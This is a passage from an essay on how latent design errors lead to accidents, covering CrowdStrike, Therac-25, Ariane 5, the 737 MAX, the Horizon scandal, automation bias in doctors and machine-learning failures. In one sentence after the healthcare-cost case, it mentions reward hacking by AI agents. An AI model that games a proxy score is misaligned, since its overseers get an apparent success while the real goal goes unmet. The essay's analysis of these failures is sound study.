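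The bound also applies only to conditions like those tested. If the laboratory had run 10,000 donation dates from the summer of 2025 through its program, every answer would have been correct, and the staff could have put the failure rate below 0.03 per cent. That figure would have been valid for summer dates, but the program would still misdate nearly every bag in February 2028. Testing more summer dates would not have revealed the fault, because it depends on 29 February.

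### The CrowdStrike outage

Falcon, a product of the American security company CrowdStrike, watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 an update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and seriously affected airlines, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published less than three weeks later, traced the crashes to a mismatch in the number of input fields, 20 versus 21.

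The part of Falcon that runs on a customer's computer is called the sensor. Some of it runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor almost everything that happens but where a bad memory access can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor from time to time, and between releases it sends out small data files that list the suspicious patterns the sensor should look for.

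In February 2024 a new version of CrowdStrike's sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Each time a relevant event occurred, the sensor collected a list of facts about it and compared them with the patterns in the latest data file. CrowdStrike's staff wrote those patterns using a definition with 21 fields, but the sensor's code collected only 20 facts.

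Nothing went wrong at first, because the early patterns all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor did not need to check the missing input. CrowdStrike released several data files of this kind in the following months. Its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes them as having "performed as expected in production".

On 19 July the company sent out two more patterns, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported a relevant event, the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20. It checked only that this place in memory was not empty. The place held a number, so the check passed, but the number was not a valid memory address, and the computer crashed when the sensor tried to read from it.

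Several checks could have prevented this.

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch | What CrowdStrike did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor program | The build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of facts | Added the comparison by 27 July |
| Tests during development | All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field | Added tests with a specific value in every field |
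| Stress test | The test pattern matched any possible value | Required a test of every new pattern |
| Validation of new patterns | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 facts | Planned a check against the number actually supplied |
| The sensor while running | It did not check whether it was reading past the end of the list | Added that check on 25 July |
| Release to customers | The company did not send the patterns out in stages | Introduced staged release |

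The first three rows shared a weakness, because nobody had compared the two numbers or tried a specific value in the 21st field. The tests and the successful updates were a long run of trials without a failure, but none of them used the missing fact. For patterns that did use it, n was zero, so the 3/n bound offered no reassurance. The validator relied on the same 21-field definition as the people who wrote the patterns, which was one half of the mismatch, so it was less independent than it looked.

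In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the fault was dormant for about five months. Once the update activated the fault, the resulting error (a meaningless number treated as a memory address) lasted only an instant before the machine failed. The error was hardly latent in the computing sense, because nobody had time to detect it.

Unless the engineers who sent the update broke a rule that CrowdStrike has not mentioned, their action was not an active failure in Reason's terms, even though it caused harm almost immediately. They had filled in a field that the definition told them to use, and their update triggered an existing fault. The clearer mistakes came earlier, when someone wrote code for 20 facts although the definition listed 21, and others designed tests that never used the last one.

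Bloomfield and Rushby list CrowdStrike among recent "system failures", in which parts that meet their own requirements interact in an unexpected way, sometimes in combination with a faulty part. This case is best described as involving both. The validator and the sensor worked with different numbers, but a program that reads past the end of a list is also defective. Checking that a read stays within the list is an ordinary precaution, and it would have prevented the crash whatever the validator had let through.

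The evidence for this account comes from CrowdStrike, the company responsible. The technical explanation is fairly secure, because CrowdStrike published part of the memory record from a crashed computer, which shows 20 valid entries followed by an invalid one. The company acknowledged that it should release such patterns in stages, but did not explain why it had not been doing so. James Reason would probably have started with that question, because a staged release could have limited the damage from almost any faulty pattern, including unforeseen ones.

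### Old software in new machines

New data exposed a fault in new code at CrowdStrike, but software can also become dangerous when the hardware around it changes. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine for cancer, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and at least three of them died. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are independent circuits and mechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the machine is in a safe state. The manufacturer left many of these out of the new model and relied on software, some of it adapted from earlier machines. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the correction. The powerful beam used to produce X-rays could then strike the patient without the usual metal target in its way.

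In a detailed investigation published in 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported that the Therac-20's software had the same fault, which had blown fuses on that machine but had not hurt anyone. The fault had therefore become active from time to time on the older machine, but the interlocks had stopped the resulting error before it reached a patient. Because the Therac-20's safety record depended on both the software and the interlocks, it was poor evidence that the software would be safe alone. In Reason's terms, the decision to remove the interlocks was a latent error, and an operator's fast typing was enough to trigger the harm.

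The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of software reused from Ariane 4. The program, part of the navigation system, converted a measurement related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that could not hold numbers above 32,767. Engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected because the number could not get that high on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained sideways speed much faster, so the number exceeded the limit and the navigation computer shut down. The calculation that failed served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5.

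It is hard to say when the fault began. The code was adequate for its original use, like the sprinklers in the warehouse that later stored foam mattresses, and a reviewer checking it against Ariane 4's requirements would have found nothing wrong. The official inquiry reported that the navigation system's specification for Ariane 5 did not include the new rocket's flight path. Avizienis and colleagues' definition of failure covers this case because it includes systems with inadequate specifications. The engineers who left the conversion unprotected had reasoned correctly about Ariane 4. The mistake was reusing their work without testing it on the new flight path.

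Ariane 5 also carried a second navigation computer because its designers had planned for random hardware failures. If one unit had worn out, switching to the other would probably have saved the rocket. But both units ran the same program and received much the same measurements, so the backup had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

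## Automation and the designer's errors

Engineers often defend automation as safer. They argue that slips by front-line workers cause most accidents, so accidents should fall when automation takes over the task. This assumes that designers add less danger than they remove, and that the people left to monitor the machine can still step in when it fails.

The claim about slips usually comes with a percentage. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) report in *State of science* that people in dangerous industries commonly attribute 50 to 90 per cent of accidents to human failure, and use such figures to justify replacing people with machines. The US road safety agency assigns 94 per cent of crashes to the driver, but it was recording the last failure before each crash and warned readers not to treat that as the cause. If a driver takes an unmarked bend too fast, the agency assigns the crash to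 the driver, even though someone else failed to put up a sign.

Some errors also have simpler fixes than automation. In the 1940s the American psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied the B-17 bomber, which had an unusual number of crash landings. The controls for the landing gear and the wing flaps were identical and side by side, and busy pilots were raising the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear control and a wedge on the flap control. After this and later work on cockpit design, according to Read and colleagues, such "pilot errors" virtually disappeared.

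Where designers do automate, the result depends on how often the machine fails and how well people cope when it does. Suppose operators' slips cause ten accidents in every million hours of running a plant by hand. The owner installs automatic control, which fails 20 times in a million hours, and keeps an operator to take over. If she rescues the plant nine times out of ten, two accidents remain. If years of watching have dulled her skill and she rescues it only half the time, there are ten again, and the owner has gained nothing. In general,

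accident rate ≈ f × m

where f is how often the automation fails and m is the share of failures from which the operator does not recover. Good engineering can make f small. But m may rise as f falls, because an operator who seldom has to act gets little practice.

### The tasks left over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper on automated plants and aircraft, the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why m rises. She began with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and wants to eliminate him. Designers err too, and she thought their errors could be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures. She wrote that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because staff report some kinds of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began.

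The designer also leaves the operator every task that the designer could not work out how to automate. The result can be an arbitrary set of duties, with little thought given to what a person needs in order to do them. Usually the operator must watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Operators need recent practice to take over a process well. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshot and had to correct themselves. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become as unskilled as a beginner. When he takes over, the process swings, and he cannot easily tell whether the original fault or his own clumsy corrections are the cause. He also takes over only when something is wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

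The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but there is no time for this in an emergency. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would never have developed those skills.

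Laboratory studies had found that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them when something goes wrong, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails, which was the problem with the gas alarm in the boiler house. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

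Owners often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The person monitoring it therefore cannot check each decision in real time. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same human judgement that the owner thought inadequate.

Bainbridge recommended that a plant shut down automatically if it can do so safely and at low cost. If a dangerous failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and nobody should build it without one. Where there is more time, operators can keep up their skills by running the process by hand for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator. However, no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and operators trained only to follow instructions will be poorly prepared to improvise.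 Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, which is unlikely to appeal to owners who automated to save money on skilled staff.

Bainbridge was not against automation. She cited research in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. The half-hour limit on sustained visual attention applies to displays where almost nothing happens. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, so her argument applies most strongly to systems that rarely fail.

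### Opaque defences and silent autopilots

Reason found a similar problem in the defences themselves. He wrote in his 1990 paper that more elaborate defences make it harder for operators to see what is happening in a system. Suppose a pump fails and a standby starts automatically. The flow stays normal, and unless a designer has provided a clear signal, the control room staff may not realise that they have lost their spare. Each further layer lets the plant absorb another fault without any visible change. Cheap computers had also moved operators away from the process, and much of the time they did little more than check that it stayed within limits.

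In *Human Error*, Reason connected this opacity with Bainbridge's ironies. According to a University of New Mexico course outline, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, his book made the point that systems had become more automated, more dangerous and better defended, and that their users might not know what was happening or what the system could do. Reason also described a catch-22 in which designers keep people in automated plants to handle emergencies that nobody could foresee, but those are the events operators have practiced least.

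The American psychologist Donald Norman blamed poor feedback for the problems that critics attributed to too much automation. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) compares three flights. In one of them, a China Airlines Boeing 747 in 1985, the outer right engine slowly lost power. The autopilot corrected the growing pull to the right until it could correct no further, and by then the crew had no time to work out what was wrong. The aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before they regained control.

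On another flight, an airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot kept it level by gradually turning the control wheel. Nobody noticed the wheel turning. The captain saw that it had turned only after the second officer mentioned an odd reading on a fuel gauge. Norman later took part in an informal re-creation of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel, although he had read the report of the original flight.

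Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer remarked that they were too low and got no answer, which was normal for this captain. United Airlines had already studied the problem by having captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulator approaches, and a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground.

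Norman then imagined a captain who hands control to a human first officer instead of an autopilot. As the fuel leaked away, the first officer would probably say that he was having to correct more and more, and wonder why. The autopilot made the same corrections without reporting them. Designers leave out such feedback because the device works well without it and the crew needs it only when something unexpected happens. Norman thought more alarms would not help much, because crews already had too many that went off at a single fixed threshold.

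Norman concluded that automation should become either less intelligent or more intelligent, because designers had reached the worst point in between. Their machines could take over routine work but could not handle every abnormality or explain what they were doing. He published the paper in 1990 in a volume that Reason co-edited. When he later wrote about self-driving cars, he summarised it as the claim that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it grow complacent.

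Better feedback, Norman's remedy, would have helped the crew of the 747, who learned of the problem too late. It would do less for a pilot who understands the fault but has lost the skill to fly by hand, so it addresses only some of Bainbridge's concerns.

### Doctors checking an AI's advice

People who supervise AI systems often check a finished answer and have time to think about it. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested how well doctors do this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of training that covered how to judge a language model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

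The doctors given sound advice scored 85 per cent on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and knew that such models make mistakes, but they still failed to catch some of the errors.

The trial had no group working without AI, so a hospital cannot use it to decide whether to adopt ChatGPT. It was also small, and half the cases in one group came with bad advice, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If Bainbridge was right about vigilance, doctors would miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, although there would be fewer errors overall.

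### Accidents that automation has prevented

Despite these errors, flying has become safer as automation has spread. Norman accepted that accident rates had fallen and that most people credited automation. The rates have continued to fall since he wrote. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight worldwide fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968 to 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. The airlines' association IATA reported seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024.

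Read and colleagues write that accident rates in more developed countries have stopped falling, and give aviation as an example, but their aviation source dates from 2003. In Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the worldwide aviation risk was still 1 in 7.9 million in the decade to 2017, and it has fallen a good deal since.

Engines, weather forecasts, training and air traffic control improved in the same decades, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement is due to automation. The evidence is more direct for some devices. A ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain that the crew has not noticed, and such crashes became much rarer after airlines installed it. This system avoids the vigilance problem because the pilots keep flying while the device, which cannot get bored, monitors for a rare event.

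Automation can be worth having even when it puts people in the weaker role. If the automatic control in the earlier example failed only twice in a million hours and the operator never recovered from a failure, there would be two accidents, compared with ten under manual control. Bainbridge's argument shows only that designers can't assume a benefit without estimating both f and m. They can easily underestimate f because it includes their own errors, which are built into every aircraft of the type.

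### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and a committee of the US House of Representatives examined the accidents.

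The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they made the nose tend to rise. Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used a small vane on the side of the nose to measure the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight. This was a latent condition, because a single faulty vane could make the aircraft dive. Most investigators would also call the decision to use one vane a latent error, though Boeing's engineers could reply that the rules allowed it. The rules forbid any single failure that would cause a catastrophe, and Boeing had rated an MCAS malfunction as less serious than catastrophic.

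The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail within seconds, correct it with a switch on the control column, and if necessary cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but without simulating a faulty vane. A faulty vane also sets off other warnings, including a violent shaking of the control column, so the test pilots had an easier problem than the crews would face. Boeing had also increased the largest movement that MCAS could make at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The assumption about pilots was a latent error, and a clear case of a designer leaving operators a task without checking that they can do it.

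Pilots did not know they had this task. In 2016 the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and the House committee reported that Boeing had promised one airline a million dollars off each aircraft if the training proved necessary. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well in a military tanker, but the two systems differed in important ways, so, as with the Therac-25, one machine's good record was weak evidence about another. Leaving MCAS out of the manual also created a latent condition, because it made pilots less likely to respond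 correctly.

Lion Air's mechanics fitted a second-hand vane to the aircraft on 28 October. A repair workshop in Florida had miscalibrated it, so it read 21 degrees too high, and the Indonesian investigators could not confirm that the mechanics had tested it afterwards. The workshop's mistake was a latent error, and the false reading in flight was the trigger.

That evening the aircraft flew from Bali to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew, who had a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the tail motor and flew on by hand. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which extends Bainbridge's argument, holds that designers treat human variability as a liability although few of their own safety measures would work without it. This crew showed the value of that variability by solving a problem that nobody had described to them. But the captain's entry in the maintenance log left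 out the shaking column and the use of the cut-off switches, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them. Because its effect was delayed, this omission was a latent failure even though it occurred at the front line, like the technician's closed valve.

On the next flight the warnings began at take-off. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up more than 20 times. He then handed over to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. Neither man used the cut-off switches. It is disputed whether this was an active failure. The standard procedure was to use the switches if the tail moved continuously, but MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped whenever the captain corrected it. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design and the crew's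 poor coordination. The term "active failure" fits the handover better than the pilots' failure to recognise a system they had never heard of.

In November 2018, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the cut-off procedure. The following month, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a software change. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The condition was now known but still latent, because on almost every flight the vanes worked and MCAS did not activate.

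Soon after the Ethiopian aircraft took off, its left vane began to give a false reading. The crew cut the power to the tail motor, as Boeing had advised, but left the engines at take-off thrust. The aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand. The flight recorder indicates that power to the motor came back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

The investigators disagree about this accident. In their final report, published in December 2022, the Ethiopians blamed the false reading on an electrical defect from the factory. The NTSB and its French counterpart thought the vane had probably hit a bird, and wanted the report to cover the crew's handling of the aircraft's speed in more detail. A bird would be a trigger from outside the system, while a factory defect would be one more latent condition. Not reducing thrust was probably an active failure by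 the crew, who had several alarms going off at once. As *Latent errors and systems disasters* points out, operators often err while trying to recover from an emergency, even when its root causes were present long before.

The FAA let the MAX return to service in the United States in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both vanes, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. These changes dealt with the latent conditions and would work whichever account of the Ethiopian vane is correct.

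### Who takes the blame

At a congressional hearing in May 2019, a senior member of the House committee said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped with the emergency. Woods and colleagues describe deciding whose error caused an accident as "fundamentally a social and psychological process". They add that huge investments depend on the answer. Changing a system because a researcher claims that its design encourages error is expensive, and usually costs much more than blaming a pilot.

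In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, even though that person had little control over what the machine did.

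One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but they were in the situation Bainbridge had described, suddenly controlling a machine they seldom flew by hand at that height. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

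Elish's idea does not mean that operators are always innocent or that blame always falls on the front line. After the MAX crashes, US prosecutors charged one of Boeing's own technical pilots with deceiving the FAA, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. He worked upstream, but he too was one person answering for decisions that involved many. Kroll and colleagues see a related danger in current AI development, arguing that many common safety measures leave operators and users to notice and control risk, and so shift responsibility to front-line developers or to the people who buy the product.

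In the British Post Office scandal, people at the front line took the blame for losses that often existed only in computer records. From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of the branches, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute about 700 people for theft, fraud or false accounting. Some went to prison and many lost their savings.

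In December 2019 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, ruled that Horizon had contained faults capable of causing such shortfalls. One came to light in 2015 at a branch serving the Scottish village of Dalmellington. When a subpostmaster recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen stayed open after she confirmed the amount, so she pressed the key repeatedly. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be missing £24,000.

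Pressing the key activated a dormant fault. It was hardly an error, since anyone might press a key again when a screen does not respond. In computing terms, the wrong balance was an error inside the system, and it stayed latent until someone noticed the duplicates. It harmed a subpostmaster only when people at the Post Office treated it as a debt or as evidence of theft. The courts added to the harm, because English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could hardly produce such evidence, since Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records.

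The subpostmasters were in a worse position than most of the operators Elish describes. When an aircraft crashes, the failure is obvious, and investigators examine the machine as well as the crew. At a Post Office branch, the only sign of trouble was a shortfall reported by Horizon itself, which made the subpostmaster look like a thief. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon or disclose its problems to the defence. In 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more.

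A public inquiry into the scandal has Reason's 1990 paper in its evidence. The inquiry's website links the paper to the closing submissions of the Department for Business and Trade, but doesn't show which point the department used it to support. The paper suits the subpostmasters' case well because it describes front-line staff who inherit defects created by others. It is more awkward for the department, which represents the government, the Post Office's only shareholder. In Reason's scheme, an owner who appoints the board and sets its goals is close to the earliest possible source of such defects.

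## Upstream flaws in machine-learning systems

Horizon's faults were in code that programmers had written, so an engineer who traced a duplicated delivery could correct the program. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, so a latent condition in it is usually a tendency to give wrong answers to some kind of input. The condition can stay hidden until a user supplies that kind of input, which triggers the error.

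People upstream still shape these tendencies by collecting the examples, choosing what the model should predict, and deciding which tests it must pass before anyone uses it.

### Data from somewhere else

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Fixed machines produced 98 per cent of its images, and portable machines, which staff wheel to patients too ill to move, produced the other 2 per cent. Training reduces the average error over all the images:

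average error = (1 − q) × e₁ + q × e₂

Here q is the share of portable images, and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates on fixed and portable images. With q at 0.02, cutting e₂ from 50 to 10 per cent lowers the average error rate by 0.8 percentage points, and cutting e₁ from 5 to 4.2 per cent lowers it by almost as much. Even a large improvement on the rare portable images therefore does little to lower the average error in training, and there are few such images to learn from.

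If the error rate is 5 per cent on other images (e₁) and 50 per cent on portable images (e₂), the model is no better than a coin toss on portable images, but its average error is only 5.9 per cent. Testing it on images from the same archive gives the same average, so the test does not reveal the problem. If a second hospital uses the model and takes 40 per cent of its X-rays with portable machines, the error rate there is 23 per cent, even though the model is unchanged.

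The first hospital could reach the same point gradually by buying more portable machines. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, list data with too few examples of some groups separately from outdated data, but class both as errors of omission. The word "error" fits the first better, because developers who trained on good data may have made no mistake if the world changed afterward, just as the engineer made none with the warehouse sprinklers.

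As a case of too few examples, Chanda and Banerjee cite a tool that Amazon built to rate applicants for software jobs from their CVs. It consistently rated women below men, and Amazon dropped it. Chanda and Banerjee think the tool probably compared applicants with Amazon's best-performing engineers, who were mostly men because most of its engineers were men. It could then have favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which appear more often on men's CVs, even if managers had assessed every employee fairly. This explanation is plausible, but Chanda and Banerjee inferred it from press reports.

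### A stand-in for the real goal

Better data do not help if developers train the model to predict the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and his colleagues studied a commercial model that helped hospitals choose patients with complex medical needs for a programme of extra care. The model predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most.

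At the hospital Obermeyer and his colleagues studied, a risk score in the top 3 per cent automatically put a patient forward for a programme of extra care. The score was a prediction of the patient's healthcare costs. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care, so they had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the threshold for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the proportion of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

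For example, if one group receives only 80 per cent as much care for the same illness, its members need 1.25 times as much illness (1/0.8) to incur the same medical bill. Training on more patients would make the model better at predicting bills but would not correct this disparity.

The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so comparing its predictions with later bills would not have revealed the problem. Kroll and colleagues write that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure hid it. That choice was a latent error that could be corrected. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a measure that combined cost with health, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 per cent. No measure would have been perfect, because even a count of diagnoses depends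 on how often a patient sees a doctor.

A similar gap between a score and its purpose is what makes reward hacking possible in AI agents.

### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, described another weakness. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use.

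They illustrated the idea with a textbook model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of about

r = β − 1/D

Suppose doctors observe early in an epidemic that cases rise by about 10 per cent a day, a growth rate r of 0.1. This fits a transmission rate β of 0.3 per day and an infectious period D of 5 days, but it also fits β = 0.15 and D = 20. Each infected person initially infects R others, where R is 1.5 in the first case and 3 in the second. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, or 6 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. Doctors cannot tell from the early data which case is right, but a hospital would need five times as many beds in the second.

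A modern machine-learning model has so many adjustable numbers that many different combinations of values may fit the same data. The combination that training produces depends partly on chance, because developers usually start from random numbers and present the examples in random order.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random choices made in training. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. But when tested on whether they could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy on such examples ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. D'Amour and his colleagues saw a similar pattern in models that detect eye disease, which differed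 little on familiar images but much more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training.

The same people trained the best and worst versions of BERT with the same data and code, so the latent condition in the worst version did not come from any difference in their decisions. Releasing that version after only the standard test might still be a latent error, especially now that the problem is well known.

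Cynthia Rudin and colleagues were more optimistic in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which mainly concerns data in tables, such as medical or loan records. If many models predict equally well, developers can choose one that is fairer or easier to understand without losing accuracy. But they must first know which property to look for. For example, they could choose between the versions of BERT by how each handles word order only if they had thought to test it.

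### No faulty line

A reviewer of the laboratory's blood-dating program could point to the line that ignored leap years, but the X-ray model has no such line. Its weakness depends on the images people give it. The model gives good answers for images from fixed machines, so the weakness would not matter at a hospital with no portable machines.

It is also hard to say that the model violates its specification, because developers often use machine learning when nobody can write down exactly what they want, such as a rule for recognising a diseased lung from the brightness of each point in an image. The weakness is also harder to correct than a fault in ordinary code. A programmer can change a single line, but retraining changes many of the model's numbers at once and may introduce errors in cases the model used to get right.

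Machine-learning systems differ from ordinary software in degree. They can also contain ordinary faults, such as errors in the code that prepares training data. Ordinary software can also depend on the conditions of use, as the Ariane 5 program did: it was adequate until engineers moved it to a new rocket. Learned behaviour usually depends on those conditions.

Car engineers have a standard for such problems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), complements an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 deals with vehicles in which every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for some situation. Its basic chain is

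functional insufficiency + triggering condition → hazardous behaviour

A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as a situation it does not cover, or a performance limit, such as a camera that does not work properly when the sun is low. The insufficiency corresponds closely to a latent condition, and the triggering condition corresponds closely to a trigger. Whether the hazardous behaviour hurts anyone depends on who is nearby and whether someone can intervene.

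Chanda and Banerjee describe a minor collision in Las Vegas that fits this scheme. A driverless shuttle bus stopped when a lorry began reversing across its path. The shuttle did not sound its horn, and the lorry's wheel clipped its bumper. The lorry driver had seen the shuttle and assumed that it would stop at a reasonable distance. The specification had a gap because nobody had provided for a reversing lorry, and the lorry was the triggering condition. The attendant on board could not sound the horn or move the shuttle, because company policy was to lock the manual controller in a storage compartment during rides. That policy was also a latent condition, but it lay in the company's rules and not in the vehicle.

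### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes in unusual detail what the software did.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software classified each object and predicted its path from its earlier positions and, for some classes, a likely goal. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. But the software treated unknown objects as stationary, and it had no goal for pedestrians who were away from a crossing. Whenever it changed an object's class, it also stopped using that object's earlier positions.

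| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
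| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. A program that kept her earlier positions could have calculated that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no earlier positions. At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

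Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because they worried that false detections would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no warning during this second. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

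The delay probably did less harm than the failure to predict her path. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop from its speed of about 20 metres per second. It was 74 metres from the point of impact with 3.9 seconds to go, and could still have stopped if it had begun braking 2.5 seconds before the impact. With 1.2 seconds left, it was only about 22 metres away, and braking at once within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed in this crash to about 23 mph.

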